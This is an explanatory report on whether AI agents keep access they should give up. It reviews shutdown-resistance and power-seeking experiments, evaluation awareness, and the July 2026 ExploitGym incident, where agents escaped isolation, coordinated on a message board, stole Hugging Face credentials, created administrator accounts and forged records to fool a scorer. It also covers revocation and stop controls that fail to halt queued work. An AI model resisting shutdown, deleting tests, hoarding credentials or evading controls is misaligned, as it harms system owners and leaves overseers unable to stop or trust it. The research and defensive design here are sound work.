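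The researchers looked for five kinds of power-seeking: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, changing the environment without authorisation, and concealment. They counted an action only if it went beyond what the task needed. For example, setting up lasting access to the machine during an ordinary configuration task would count.

Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the transcripts and flagged 51 of the 2,800 tasks. Two human annotators reviewed all 51 and upheld 40. The share of tasks with an upheld flag was 5.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.5% for GPT-5.2, 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.6, and below 1% for the other four models, including 0% for Grok 4 Fast.

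The correction works better for false alarms than for misses. The annotators checked 51 randomly chosen tasks that the judge had passed, then some more, and agreed with the judge every time. Azarm and colleagues then assumed that the judge was right about all 2,749. Agreement on the 51 tasks alone would allow a miss rate of up to about 6%, as high as the worst corrected rate in the study. The judge was also instructed not to flag unnecessary administrator rights where using them was standard practice. That makes sense for a study of power-seeking, but it excludes much of what least privilege is meant to prevent.

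Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, but its result is also the hardest to interpret. After finishing its task, the model often started the next one on the list, guessing what it involved from the name. The researchers think that many of these cases were due to hallucination or lack of skill. Taking on extra tasks could still do damage on a live system, but it doesn't show an interest in power.

In two of the four conditions, the prompt included a threat to terminate the model if fewer than 70% of its tests passed. The judge flagged 14 of 700 tasks for power-seeking in the baseline and 7 of 700 with the threat alone. When the prompt said that someone would review the work for shortcuts, the judge flagged 15 tasks with the threat and 15 without it. The threat had no clear effect on power-seeking overall, but it did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which checked its score and went back to repair earlier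 tasks when it fell below 70%. The judge classed this as self-preservation, and Opus wrote that it wanted to get above the threshold. But it tried to do so by completing more of the assigned work, and it said so openly.

### Refusing to stop

Power-seeking was less common in *SysAdmin* than other failures. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini sometimes cheated on the tests that checked their work. After 15 turns of trouble with a server, GPT-5.2 deleted a test script. Grok 4 Fast avoided cheating mainly by giving up early, and it completed at most 43% of its tasks in any condition.

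Models also refused to stop. In some runs the researchers sent a security alert telling the model to abandon its task, with a code that the model's instructions had given as proof of authenticity. Opus 4.6 rejected 60% to 70% of the alerts as attempts to trick it, because they arrived as user messages and someone could have copied the code. The researchers had no other way to message a Claude model mid-conversation. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and asked for a signed message, although no system for signing messages existed. Grok 4 also treated the alerts as an attack, and did so about twice as often when it faced the termination threat.

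A log would record all three models continuing to work after a valid order to stop. Their stated reason was doubt about who sent the order, a sensible concern for a system that attackers try to manipulate. Grok's response to the threat is harder to explain this way, because the threat didn't make the alert any less credible.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A simpler experiment had started an argument about refusals like these. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems, which the models requested one at a time with a command. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script that shut the model down. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with the script and carry on.

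Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) summarises the results for thirteen models. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction stated that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, proposed the less alarming explanation that the instructions were ambiguous. The user had told the model to finish the problems and also to accept a shutdown that would prevent this, without saying which mattered more. The Google DeepMind researchers built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem and so triggered its own shutdown. By this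 strict standard, the model complied in 7% of runs with no advance instruction and in 84% when told beforehand to allow the shutdown.

The researchers then told the model plainly that the shutdown took priority and that it should keep requesting problems. It complied in all 1,000 runs, and it also complied every time when the message added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. With the same clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs. Finally, the researchers kept the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time.

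A commenter on the post objected that a model can have a reason to avoid shutdown and still obey a clear instruction. It may infer that staying on would help with its task but give more weight to the instruction. One reply distinguished this narrow reasoning about the current task from a general drive to survive, and argued that the experiment offers no real evidence of such a drive. The commenter thought the narrow reasoning was worrying enough, since a model could work out again in every session that staying on is useful.

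The narrow kind matters for leases, because unfinished work alone gives the coding agent an incentive to keep write access. The run with the late shutdown fits the earlier calculation that keeping a token is worth nothing once the agent's objective is complete. It also suggests that a developer can deal with much of the problem by stating in advance that expiry takes priority over finishing the task. However, Rajamanoharan and Nanda warn that their wording might fail in a modified version of the test, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than theirs.

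A small replication supports both sets of results. In BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week research project ran Palisade's code on o4-mini. The model interfered with the shutdown in about 15 of 100 runs under the original prompts and in none of 100 under the clarified ones. Thorstad concludes that the remaining problem lies largely with Grok 4. This fits the results for models that were told to allow the shutdown, but without that instruction o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4 did.

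### Stop requests that an agent can check

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models and also considered who was making the request to stop. They cut 150 recorded agent sessions at ten points each and inserted a request to stop at each point. The agent could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask for a check of the request's digital signature. Seven models each faced six kinds of request at every point, for a total of 63,000 tests.

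The models failed to stop in 0.8% of tests based on a set of software bugs, 3.6% of those based on command-line tasks, and 1.4% of those based on real developers' conversations. In a smaller set of tests, the researchers removed the signature check and everything else that identified a trusted operator. They also hid stop requests in files and query results, where an agent should ignore them. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

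| Model | Didn't stop, with signature check | Didn't stop, without it | Wrongly stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

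A single measure can be misleading. Fable 5 carried on in nearly a quarter of tests when it had no signature system for checking the stop request, which looks like resistance, but it always stopped when it had one. Gemini 3.1 Pro looked obedient in both conditions, but it also stopped for most of the hidden requests, so an attacker could have halted it easily. Doubt about the sender probably explains much of Fable's result, though the signature system also reminded the agent that stopping was an option. Across all models and both benchmarks, in 77% of the failures without that system, the agent kept working without formally postponing or refusing the request.

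In 60.8% of the failures in developers' conversations, the agent kept going even after the check confirmed that the request was genuine. Kimi K3 verified one scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was complete but not yet submitted. It treated another request, which cited a nearly exhausted budget, as a reason to apply the fix quickly. The coding agent might react the same way to a warning that its lease is about to end. Clear priorities and enough time to save the work would help.

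The failure rates also include some misunderstandings. Among failures in developers' conversations that the researchers assigned a reason, 18.5% were cases where the agent agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. In another 25.8%, the agent put the task first, and in 20.7% it found the request suspicious.

In the main tests, agents were least likely to carry on when they were told in the request that the task itself was cancelled. This fits an incentive to finish the task, since there was nothing left to finish. But they were almost as compliant in developers' conversations when a human overseer ordered an emergency halt, even though they still had a reason to finish. The wording of a request may therefore matter as much as what the agent stands to gain.

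Biyani and colleagues recorded only how an agent responded to a request, and in the two benchmark sets they didn't run the agent's commands. Their tests therefore measure how often agents carry on, but not whether those agents would also disable a shutdown.

### Tests that models recognise

A low rate of holding on to access is weaker evidence if the model knew it was being tested. Researchers call this knowledge evaluation awareness. It is a particular problem for experiments on access, because a model that expected someone to check its permissions might return them promptly in the test and behave differently in deployment.

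Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues searched the models' replies and readable reasoning summaries for signs that the models suspected a test. They found 11 clear cases in 1,680 runs, and in 10 of them the agent didn't take the shortcut. In one of those 10, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that if it violated policy, "I'd fail an alignment test." In the eleventh, the same model took the shortcut anyway. Eleven is a minimum, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down and some providers encrypt their models' reasoning.

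Awareness of being tested can also make behaviour look worse. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of the puzzle in 33% of the runs in which it failed to comply. When the model was instructed to allow the shutdown, it failed less often, but its reasoning raised this possibility in 89% of those failures. If a model interprets bypassing the shutdown script as part of its task, it will try to bypass it. The high rates in the maths test may therefore overstate resistance, just as the low rates in office tasks may understate it.

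Biyani and colleagues report that outside judges were significantly less likely to recognise a test built from a real developer's conversation than one built from a benchmark. The failure rate in those conversations was 1.4%, between the rates for the two benchmarks, so there is no sign that models behave much worse when a test is less obvious. This comparison is rough, because the tasks and software also differed.

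### Short jobs with nothing to save for

These tests are also short. *Instrumental Choices* limits each run to 30 minutes of working time, and *SysAdmin* allows 25 turns per task. The *SysAdmin* judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns and 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Longer tasks are also harder, and Gemini's wandering accounts for part of the difference, but short tests may still understate what happens over a whole night of repairs.

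Access was seldom useful to agents after the current task. In *Instrumental Choices*, only the support job involved later work, since hidden notes might help a future session. Agents left such notes or bypassed the approved handover in 2 of 240 runs. An agent that did so would not take part in the future session, so it had little to gain. In the jobs with an expiring machine or training run, more time helped only with the current task. In the shutdown experiments, agents had a reason to keep running only until they finished their task.

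*SysAdmin* came closest to giving access a lasting value, because the same model used the same machine for ten tasks. But the model kept its permissions between tasks without having to request them again. It could lose everything if its test scores fell too low, but it couldn't lose permissions one at a time or regain them by request. The model therefore never faced the coding agent's choice at minute eleven between returning its token and keeping it.

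## What records of deployed agents show

In the experiments described so far, researchers decided what access an agent had and when it ended. In everyday use, the people who run agents decide this, and company records contain far more evidence of people prolonging access than of agents doing so.

### Why users stop reading requests

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of its requests for permission to act. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Neither post states how many requests or users it covers, so the rise may only reflect a different way of counting.

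An approval rate doesn't show whether anyone reads the requests. If one request in a hundred is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99% of them, and someone who clicks without looking approves 100%. To tell the two apart, Anthropic paid an outside firm to run a coding study with 1,053 professional testers. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

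The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than an engineer protecting a live service. Anthropic also published the result in support of a product that replaces human review. Neither point explains the fall from 17% to 5%, but fatigue may not be the only reason for it, since testers who click quickly also get through more requests.

Users are pickier about larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests for single actions. Some may have rejected plans because of their design rather than their risks. Still, a request for twenty minutes of write access is more like a plan than a single command, so the engineer on call may review it properly as long as such requests stay rare.

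Many users avoid permission requests by writing a standing rule. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that lets Claude Code run certain shell commands without asking, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Some rules allow any command, and others allow any program written in a language such as Python, which gives the agent nearly as much access. Anthropic reports figures of 5% and 43% respectively, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with a rule. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

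A user who writes such a rule faces much the same choice as the coding agent at minute eleven. Each new request takes some of the user's attention, so a lasting permission is worth more than one that someone must approve again. An agent could encourage such rules by asking more often than it needs to, but we can't tell from these figures whether any agent does.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a second model reviews the riskier actions instead of the user. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study. Auto mode also suspends the user's broadest standing rules, but they stay in the settings file and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode.

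The reviewing model can also treat a single approval as lasting. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped during employees' sessions, and the reviewing model missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because they had approved a similar action earlier.

### Permissions that nobody removed

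The best-known statistics on excess permissions are older than today's agents. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Igibek Koishybayev and colleagues in which 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. A workflow is a script that GitHub runs automatically, for example to test code after each change. These scripts don't choose their permissions, and a share this close to 100% suggests that most of the excess came from default settings.

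Parkinson and colleagues also cite a 2023 Microsoft analysis of several cloud services, in which accounts used only 1% of the permissions they held. *Least-privilege access* (Rijo, 2026) gives a Microsoft figure of under 5%. Some unused permissions are still necessary, such as the right to restore a backup, which a company may need only once in several years. But rare emergencies can hardly account for most of the unused 95% or more.

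People outside a company can keep access in the same way. Rijo describes an advertising agency that still had access to a former client's Google Merchant Center account, which holds a shop's product listings, about six years after it stopped working for the client. When the agency closed its own account in March 2026, the client's account closed with it. The client could have removed the agency at any time but hadn't.

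If an investigator finds that the coding agent still has write access a week after its repair, the most likely explanation is therefore that nobody revoked it. To show that the agent kept it deliberately, the investigator would need evidence of the agent's own actions.

Surveys suggest that many companies could not produce that evidence. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers, 70% of whom said they now let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Although 84% said they could see how their AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. About a quarter reported that an agent had connected to a system without security approval, and similar shares reported that one had accessed data it shouldn't have or started an action nobody had approved.

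These answers are self-reported, and they don't separate agents that sought extra access from badly configured ones. Raghu Nandakumara, an executive at the security company Illumio, told Zorz that companies put off restricting a new agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes."

### Agents that found another credential

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its agents misbehaved. In one, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and started searching configuration files for other tokens instead of asking for permission. An expired lease could produce the same kind of error, so the coding agent might do the same at minute twenty-one. In another case, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, but auto mode blocked the attempt.

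Anthropic says that in the typical case the agent is overeager, meaning that it tries to solve the user's problem but goes further than the user would allow. The company wrote in March that it did not see agents pursuing goals of their own in practice. The examples fit this description, since each extra permission would have helped with the task. But the published cases are a selection, and Anthropic doesn't report how often agents met an authentication error and asked for help.

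In April 2026, an agent caused a deletion at PocketOS, a software company, with a broad standing token it had found. The case shows the danger of leaving powerful tokens where agents can find them. A token limited to the agent's task would probably have prevented the deletion. Because the agent had no temporary access to extend, the case is not evidence of whether an agent would try to keep access that was about to end.

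### The July 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew access that its agents had been misusing, and within days other agents had regained much of it. This happened during ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software, rather than in ordinary use. Each agent in the test has to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, by exploiting one particular flaw in a program. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without the internet, but it let them download software from an internal package server. They used that server to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and some then broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets.

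The table draws on OpenAI's technical report and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works at the safety group Redwood Research.

| Access | Who granted it | How it ended | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credential for the package server | OpenAI, as standing access | OpenAI withdrew it on July 5 and 6 | Agents in new runs found another way to exchange messages and reach the internet on July 8 |
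| Administrator rights on the package server, from June 26 | Nobody | OpenAI took the server offline on July 5 | Agents gained administrator rights on its replacement on July 13 |
| Hugging Face users' credentials, from July 10 | Nobody; an agent found them in a public dataset | Hugging Face locked the agents out on July 13 | Some agents waited, and one told the others |
| Administrator rights on the replacement server, from July 13 | Nobody | On July 20, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had created | OpenAI blocked the test from running |

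None of this access was a lease, so no agent had the option of renewing it properly. In the first row, the agents that got back on the internet within three days had not lost anything themselves, because OpenAI had paused the tests, wiped the messages and started new runs on July 7. Their return therefore doesn't show resistance to revocation, although it looks like it. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agent behind the main message board didn't know that others had set one up a few hours earlier, so agents facing the same obstacles evidently found the same kind of solution more than once.

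Training may have made this more likely. OpenAI had trained the main model involved during the weeks when agents could still use the earlier message board and internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to this model, and that training then reinforced them. A model can learn this way to look for a kind of access even if no agent remembers having had it.

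Two events come closer to hoarding. After agents gained administrator rights in June, one of them created a lasting user account on the server, like the second key in the earlier example. On July 19, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left on the server and used it to create new administrator credentials for themselves. That access had outlasted the runs that first obtained it. OpenAI doesn't report whether the earlier agents left the material for others to find.

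### What the agents seemed to want

Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face at its busiest hour and label each agent's apparent reasons for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the program that would score their work, or information about it | 97 |
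| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents took an interest in the scorer because they mistakenly believed it would check their transcripts and reject any flags obtained without exploiting the specified flaw. They had already worked out how to produce flags that way, and OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. They could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks, so breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing. An investigator estimating how much an agent stands to gain from keeping access therefore has to consider what the agent believes about its reward as well as how the reward works.

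Task difficulty also played a large part. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This resembles the experiments in which agents took forbidden shortcuts mostly when the official route was blocked. However, agents stuck on a task they can't solve also keep working for longer, which gives them more time to find the board.

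The 66 agents with a general interest in infrastructure or credentials are the best evidence in these records of agents acquiring access before they have a specific use for it. OpenAI adds that some agents stopped considering their own tasks and collected access and credentials that might help the group. The earlier calculation of a token's value left out the benefit to other agents because it counted only the agent's own later work. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of needing a credential again and can share it with 99 others, each with the same independent chance. The probability that at least one of the 100 will need it is 63%. An agent that values the others' success then has a much stronger reason to keep the credential, even if its own run is about to end.

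Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to end their own runs, because the results would help the other agents. One had a very large remaining budget but reasoned that its own chances of success were close to zero and concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another tried to delay its experiment by two hours but apparently went through with it after a second agent urged it to keep its promise. These agents mostly believed that the scorer would reject their work anyway, so more running time was worth little to them. This is evidence against a drive to keep running for its own sake, but agents with a good chance of success might have chosen differently.

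### When the credentials stopped working

The closest evidence in these records of how agents react to revocation comes from July 13, when Hugging Face shut the intruders out. Wijk and colleagues partly quote and partly paraphrase three agents. One found that a token had expired, considered making a new one, saw that it lacked the access to do so, and decided to wait. Another attributed an error message to an overloaded service and waited for the service to recover. A third recognised that its credential was no longer valid and posted this on the message board so that others would stop relying on it.

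The first agent looked for a way to replace its token, the second didn't realise it had been shut out, and the third accepted the loss. Wijk and colleagues don't count how many agents reacted in each way. Few agents were left to observe, because a large share of those on the board had stopped running at about the same time early on July 12. The investigators think an outside process ended them, probably without warning.

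Agents regained administrator rights on OpenAI's package server on the same day that Hugging Face locked them out. They may have been trying to replace the access they had just lost, but neither report establishes this, and agents had been attacking the package server long before they reached Hugging Face.

Many agents knew they were breaking the rules and wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One agent refused on ethical grounds to reboot or delete Hugging Face's servers but continued to use the stolen credentials. Others left the group. Almost none considered alerting a human, and none did.

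OpenAI ran these agents without the safeguards it uses in its products, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a deployed coding agent would act. In a later test, the company found that adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. This test is the closest thing to a comparison group for this incident, but it measured break-ins rather than attempts to keep access.

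### Reading motives from logs

Explanations of the attack changed as investigators saw more evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, described an intruder that worked through many short-lived machines and kept moving the channel it used to send instructions. The company could use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the intruder's actions and list the credentials it had touched, but it could not tell which model was responsible. The log alone would be consistent with a criminal who wanted lasting access.

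In its first explanation, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that most agents had mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while roughly 30% of the 100 agents in the table had mainly wanted solutions. They add that the two aims were often hard to tell apart. Each reading relied on better evidence than the last, but a company with only an access log would have stopped at the first reading.

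Even the full transcripts have weaknesses. The investigators had about 1,300 of them, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack, to analyse most of them. They caught it making errors and siding with the agents, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts also contained false records that agents had inserted while testing ways to fool the scorer. Those the investigators found were all small and obvious, but better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

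The choice of transcripts affects the numbers too, because the investigators selected them by searching for signs of the message board or the break-in. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in, but OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000 in all, the roughly 700 attackers would be 3.5% of them. Neither figure is the chance that an agent will misuse access when it gets the opportunity, since many of the other agents either never found the board or had a task they could solve.

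### Cases that go unreported

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during testing. OpenAI had missed earlier warning signs. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led staff to the agents' activity on the package server, and the responders on duty advised that the test didn't need to be stopped.

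OpenAI took nine days to trace an attack by hundreds of agents to its own test, so a coding agent that keeps its token for a few extra minutes will probably never appear in an incident report. Agents that return their tokens as soon as the tests pass probably won't appear in one either. To estimate how often agents prolong their access, a company would have to record its ordinary leases too, including who requested each renewal and whether the agent still had work to do.

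## What can still happen after access is revoked

Even a complete record of leases would not show everything that resulted from an agent's access. Revoking a token blocks later requests that use it, but does not cancel work that other systems have already accepted. This is true whether a timer, a person or an exhausted budget triggers the revocation.

During its twenty minutes of access, the coding agent might queue a restart job, schedule a clean-up for three in the morning, use its token to obtain another token for a deployment tool, and hand some tests to a second agent. Each of these can still take effect after the twenty minutes end unless the system responsible for it rechecks the original grant. When a token is revoked, Vault also revokes the leases created with it, but only those that Vault issued.

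*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) adds two less obvious cases. An agent can keep a stored copy of data after it loses access to the source, and an automatic retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, found more research on how agents build up and retrieve stored information, including permissions and credentials, than on how they give it up.

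An operator who wants to stop an agent usually relies on a few signals, but *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains that each one proves little.

| Signal | What it establishes | What can still take effect |
|---|---|---|
| The system confirms a cancellation | It accepted the request to cancel, or tried to act on it | The underlying work, its subtasks and messages already sent |
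| The agent's process exits | One program has stopped | Remote tasks, schedules, queued jobs and credentials held elsewhere |
| The issuer revokes the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Credentials derived from it, stored approvals and work already accepted |

### A message left in the queue

All three signals can be correct while the agent's work continues. In Zhu and Wang's example, a worker program on another machine serves two grants, A and B. Work under grant A puts a message in a durable queue, which keeps messages until a worker processes them, and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then cancels the task, receives a confirmation, revokes the token and sees the process exit. But the queue had already accepted the message, so the worker can pick it up later and turn the reservation into a real change.

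If the coding agent had queued a restart of the production service this way, the log would show the restart under the agent's name after its lease had ended, when the agent might no longer be running.

Shutting down the worker would prevent the change, but it would also stop the work that grant B still authorises. If the worker keeps running, leftover work from grant A can continue as if grant B had covered it.

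### Closing every path from one grant

Zhu and Wang propose a procedure that ends everything that depends on one grant and leaves other work running. First, a central ledger marks the grant as retired, and from then on nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. The ledger also fixes the list of services, queues and outstanding messages that the procedure must account for. Work that already has permission can still go through at this stage, because the services that carry it out have not yet started rejecting it.

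The next step is to find the work that relies on the retired grant. A task that grant B alone could authorise may continue only after a new authorisation decision records it under B and leaves the operation unchanged. A task that needs both grants has to end.

Each service that can make a lasting change then sets up a barrier against the retired grant. Suppose the ledger retires the coding agent's grant at 20:00 (minutes and seconds) on the lease's clock, and the production service sets up its barrier at 20:02. The service accepts a write at 20:01 and must issue a receipt for it, but refuses one at 20:03. It uses its own log to determine whether a write came before the barrier, since the logs of different systems have no common order.

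Queue reports can miss a message in transit even when they are all correct. One system can report an empty outgoing queue just before it sends a message, and another can report an empty incoming queue just before that message arrives. The procedure therefore gives every message its own identifier and matches it to exactly one outcome: a listed system accepted it, a barrier refused it, or it expired under an enforced deadline. Comparing the number of messages sent and received would not be enough, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out.

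Finally, each service signs a report, and a verifier combines the reports into one of three verdicts. "Quiescent" means that the old grant can no longer cause new effects. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found something still outstanding, such as an open task or an unmatched message. "Indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or contradictory. A timeout or the agent's assurance that it has stopped can't change either of the other verdicts to "quiescent". If a service offers no way to list or block its pending work, the verdict is "indeterminate". A "quiescent" verdict doesn't undo changes that a service accepted before its barrier was up.

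Zhu and Wang tested the procedure on 17 cases, using a separate worker process that had scheduled a change before anyone tried to stop it. The late change went through in both cases with cancellation alone and in the one case where they retired the grant but set up no barrier. With the barrier, the service refused the change in both cases, and in two more where a program restarted or worked from outdated records. All 17 cases ended as expected, and a separately written checker rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to break the rules.

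These results show that the barrier caused the difference in outcomes and that the program follows its own rules. The changes were harmless local records and no outside service took part, so the results don't show how well the procedure would work in a company. The guarantee also depends on a complete list of the places where the agent's work could take effect, which a company with many connected services may struggle to produce.

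### Stop buttons that miss work in progress

Many agents run on software frameworks with built-in controls for cancelling, timing out or pausing for approval. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested these controls in six frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The main tests used small scripted programs instead of a language model, so an agent's motives could not have affected the results.

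In every framework, at least one kind of tool could still make its change after the framework reported the run as cancelled. This often depended on a technical detail that an operator would never see. In three of the frameworks, for example, the same tool stopped properly when it ran as ordinary asynchronous Python code, but not when it ran on a separate thread.

Timeout behavior varied more across frameworks. In three of them, a change could still take effect after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the work had finished and the change had been made. OpenAI's SDK avoids the problem by not allowing time limits on tools it can't interrupt.

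Approval pauses failed in all five frameworks that offer approval before an action. If a model proposes two actions in one step and the framework pauses for approval of one, the other goes ahead while the person is still deciding. In one demonstration, a web request reached its destination about half a second before the rejection that should have stopped it. Khan ran four live models on three tasks chosen to provoke the fault, and an action went ahead during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary use, since models mostly made their changes one at a time on customer-service tasks that Khan had not designed.

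LangGraph also reruns the interrupted step from the beginning after an approval, so a change made earlier in that step happens twice. An investigator could mistake the second change for an agent reusing an approval, although the model asked for it only once. Khan found 13 public bug reports of related failures, six of them about repeated work, but these reports aren't enough to tell how common such failures are.

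To fix this, Khan built a gate outside the framework and required every action to pass through it. In the same 1,200 runs, the gate let no action through early, but it can't stop an action that reaches a service by another route.

Other systems offer weaker guarantees. *Airlock* (2026) lists the stop controls of several frameworks and notes that in A2A, a protocol through which agents delegate tasks to one another, a cancellation is attempted "but success is not guaranteed". *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) sets a stricter standard for the software around a model. After a stop, no tool may start, open approval requests must close, helper agents must stop too, and the model must later receive an accurate account of what happened. The paper describes a stop that closes an approval request and is reported to the model as "denied, do not retry". A model that then gave up on a permitted action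 because of this false message would look unusually obedient.

PORTICO, the monitor that ends a coding agent's access after each subtask, does better on access that stays open too long. Santos-Grueiro tested six other cases in which a script tried to change something using access from a finished subtask. All six changes went through when access wasn't revoked, and none did when it was. The results were the same when a language model received a planted instruction to reuse its old access. Every attempt was prompted by the script or the planted instruction.

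A call that PORTICO permits just before access ends may also take effect just after it ends. Santos-Grueiro avoided this in the tests by handling one request at a time. A system that handles several at once would have to check each call again immediately before it takes effect.

### Checking at the last possible moment

Santos-Grueiro generalizes this second check into a rule called commit-time authorization, in the same study that tested how agents respond to withdrawn approval. The rule applies at the commit point, the last moment when a system can still prevent an action's lasting effect. At that point, the service must have at least one complete and current justification for the exact change it is about to make. A justification has up to five parts, shown here for the coding agent's write.

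| Part | What the service checks |
|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force and covers this exact change |
| Premises | The configuration file is still the version that the approval was based on |
| Dependencies | Any required steps, such as tests, have finished |
| Binding | The target, operation and content match the approved change |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled or replaced this run of the agent |

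Every justification needs a grant and a binding. The service's policy decides which of the other parts apply.

Checking each part separately can allow something that no owner approved. In Santos-Grueiro's example, someone approves a change to a support ticket at version 7 (approval 3). The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone approves the change for that version (approval 4) but later withdraws that approval.

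| | Approval 3 | Approval 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Still in force | Yes | No |
| Given for the current version | No | Yes |

Suppose a service checks whether any approval is in force and finds approval 3. It then looks for evidence covering the current version, version 8, and finds the record from approval 4. Both checks pass, so the change goes ahead, although no current approval covers version 8. The service can prevent this by requiring each piece of evidence to be labeled with its approval, and accepting a set of evidence only if all the labels match. The change can still go ahead under a second approval if that one is complete. Santos-Grueiro found this mixing of approvals only in constructed cases, so it is a known weakness of checking these items separately but not yet a documented cause of failures.

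A write can still go through after access is revoked if the owner withdraws approval between the service's check and the write. A service that stores both the approvals and the data can prevent this by checking and writing in one indivisible operation. But often one service stores the approvals and another stores the data, and the second can't keep the approvals from changing while it writes.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation for one exact change to one version of the data, with an expiry time and a unique number. The data service uses up the reservation in the same operation that makes the change, so an agent can't use it again.

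The reservation narrows the gap between check and action but doesn't close it. If the coding agent gets a ten-second reservation and the engineer withdraws approval one second later, the write can still go through during the remaining nine seconds, plus a small allowance for differences between the two services' clocks. Immediate revocation would need a reservation that the owner can cancel, or one operation that spans both services.

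Very short reservations can also expire before a change finishes. Almost no changes finished within a tenth of a second when sixteen workers shared one client program. When each worker had its own program, running on cloud machines, about 96% did. When all sixteen tried to change the same item, only one succeeded, because its change created a new version that the other reservations did not cover.

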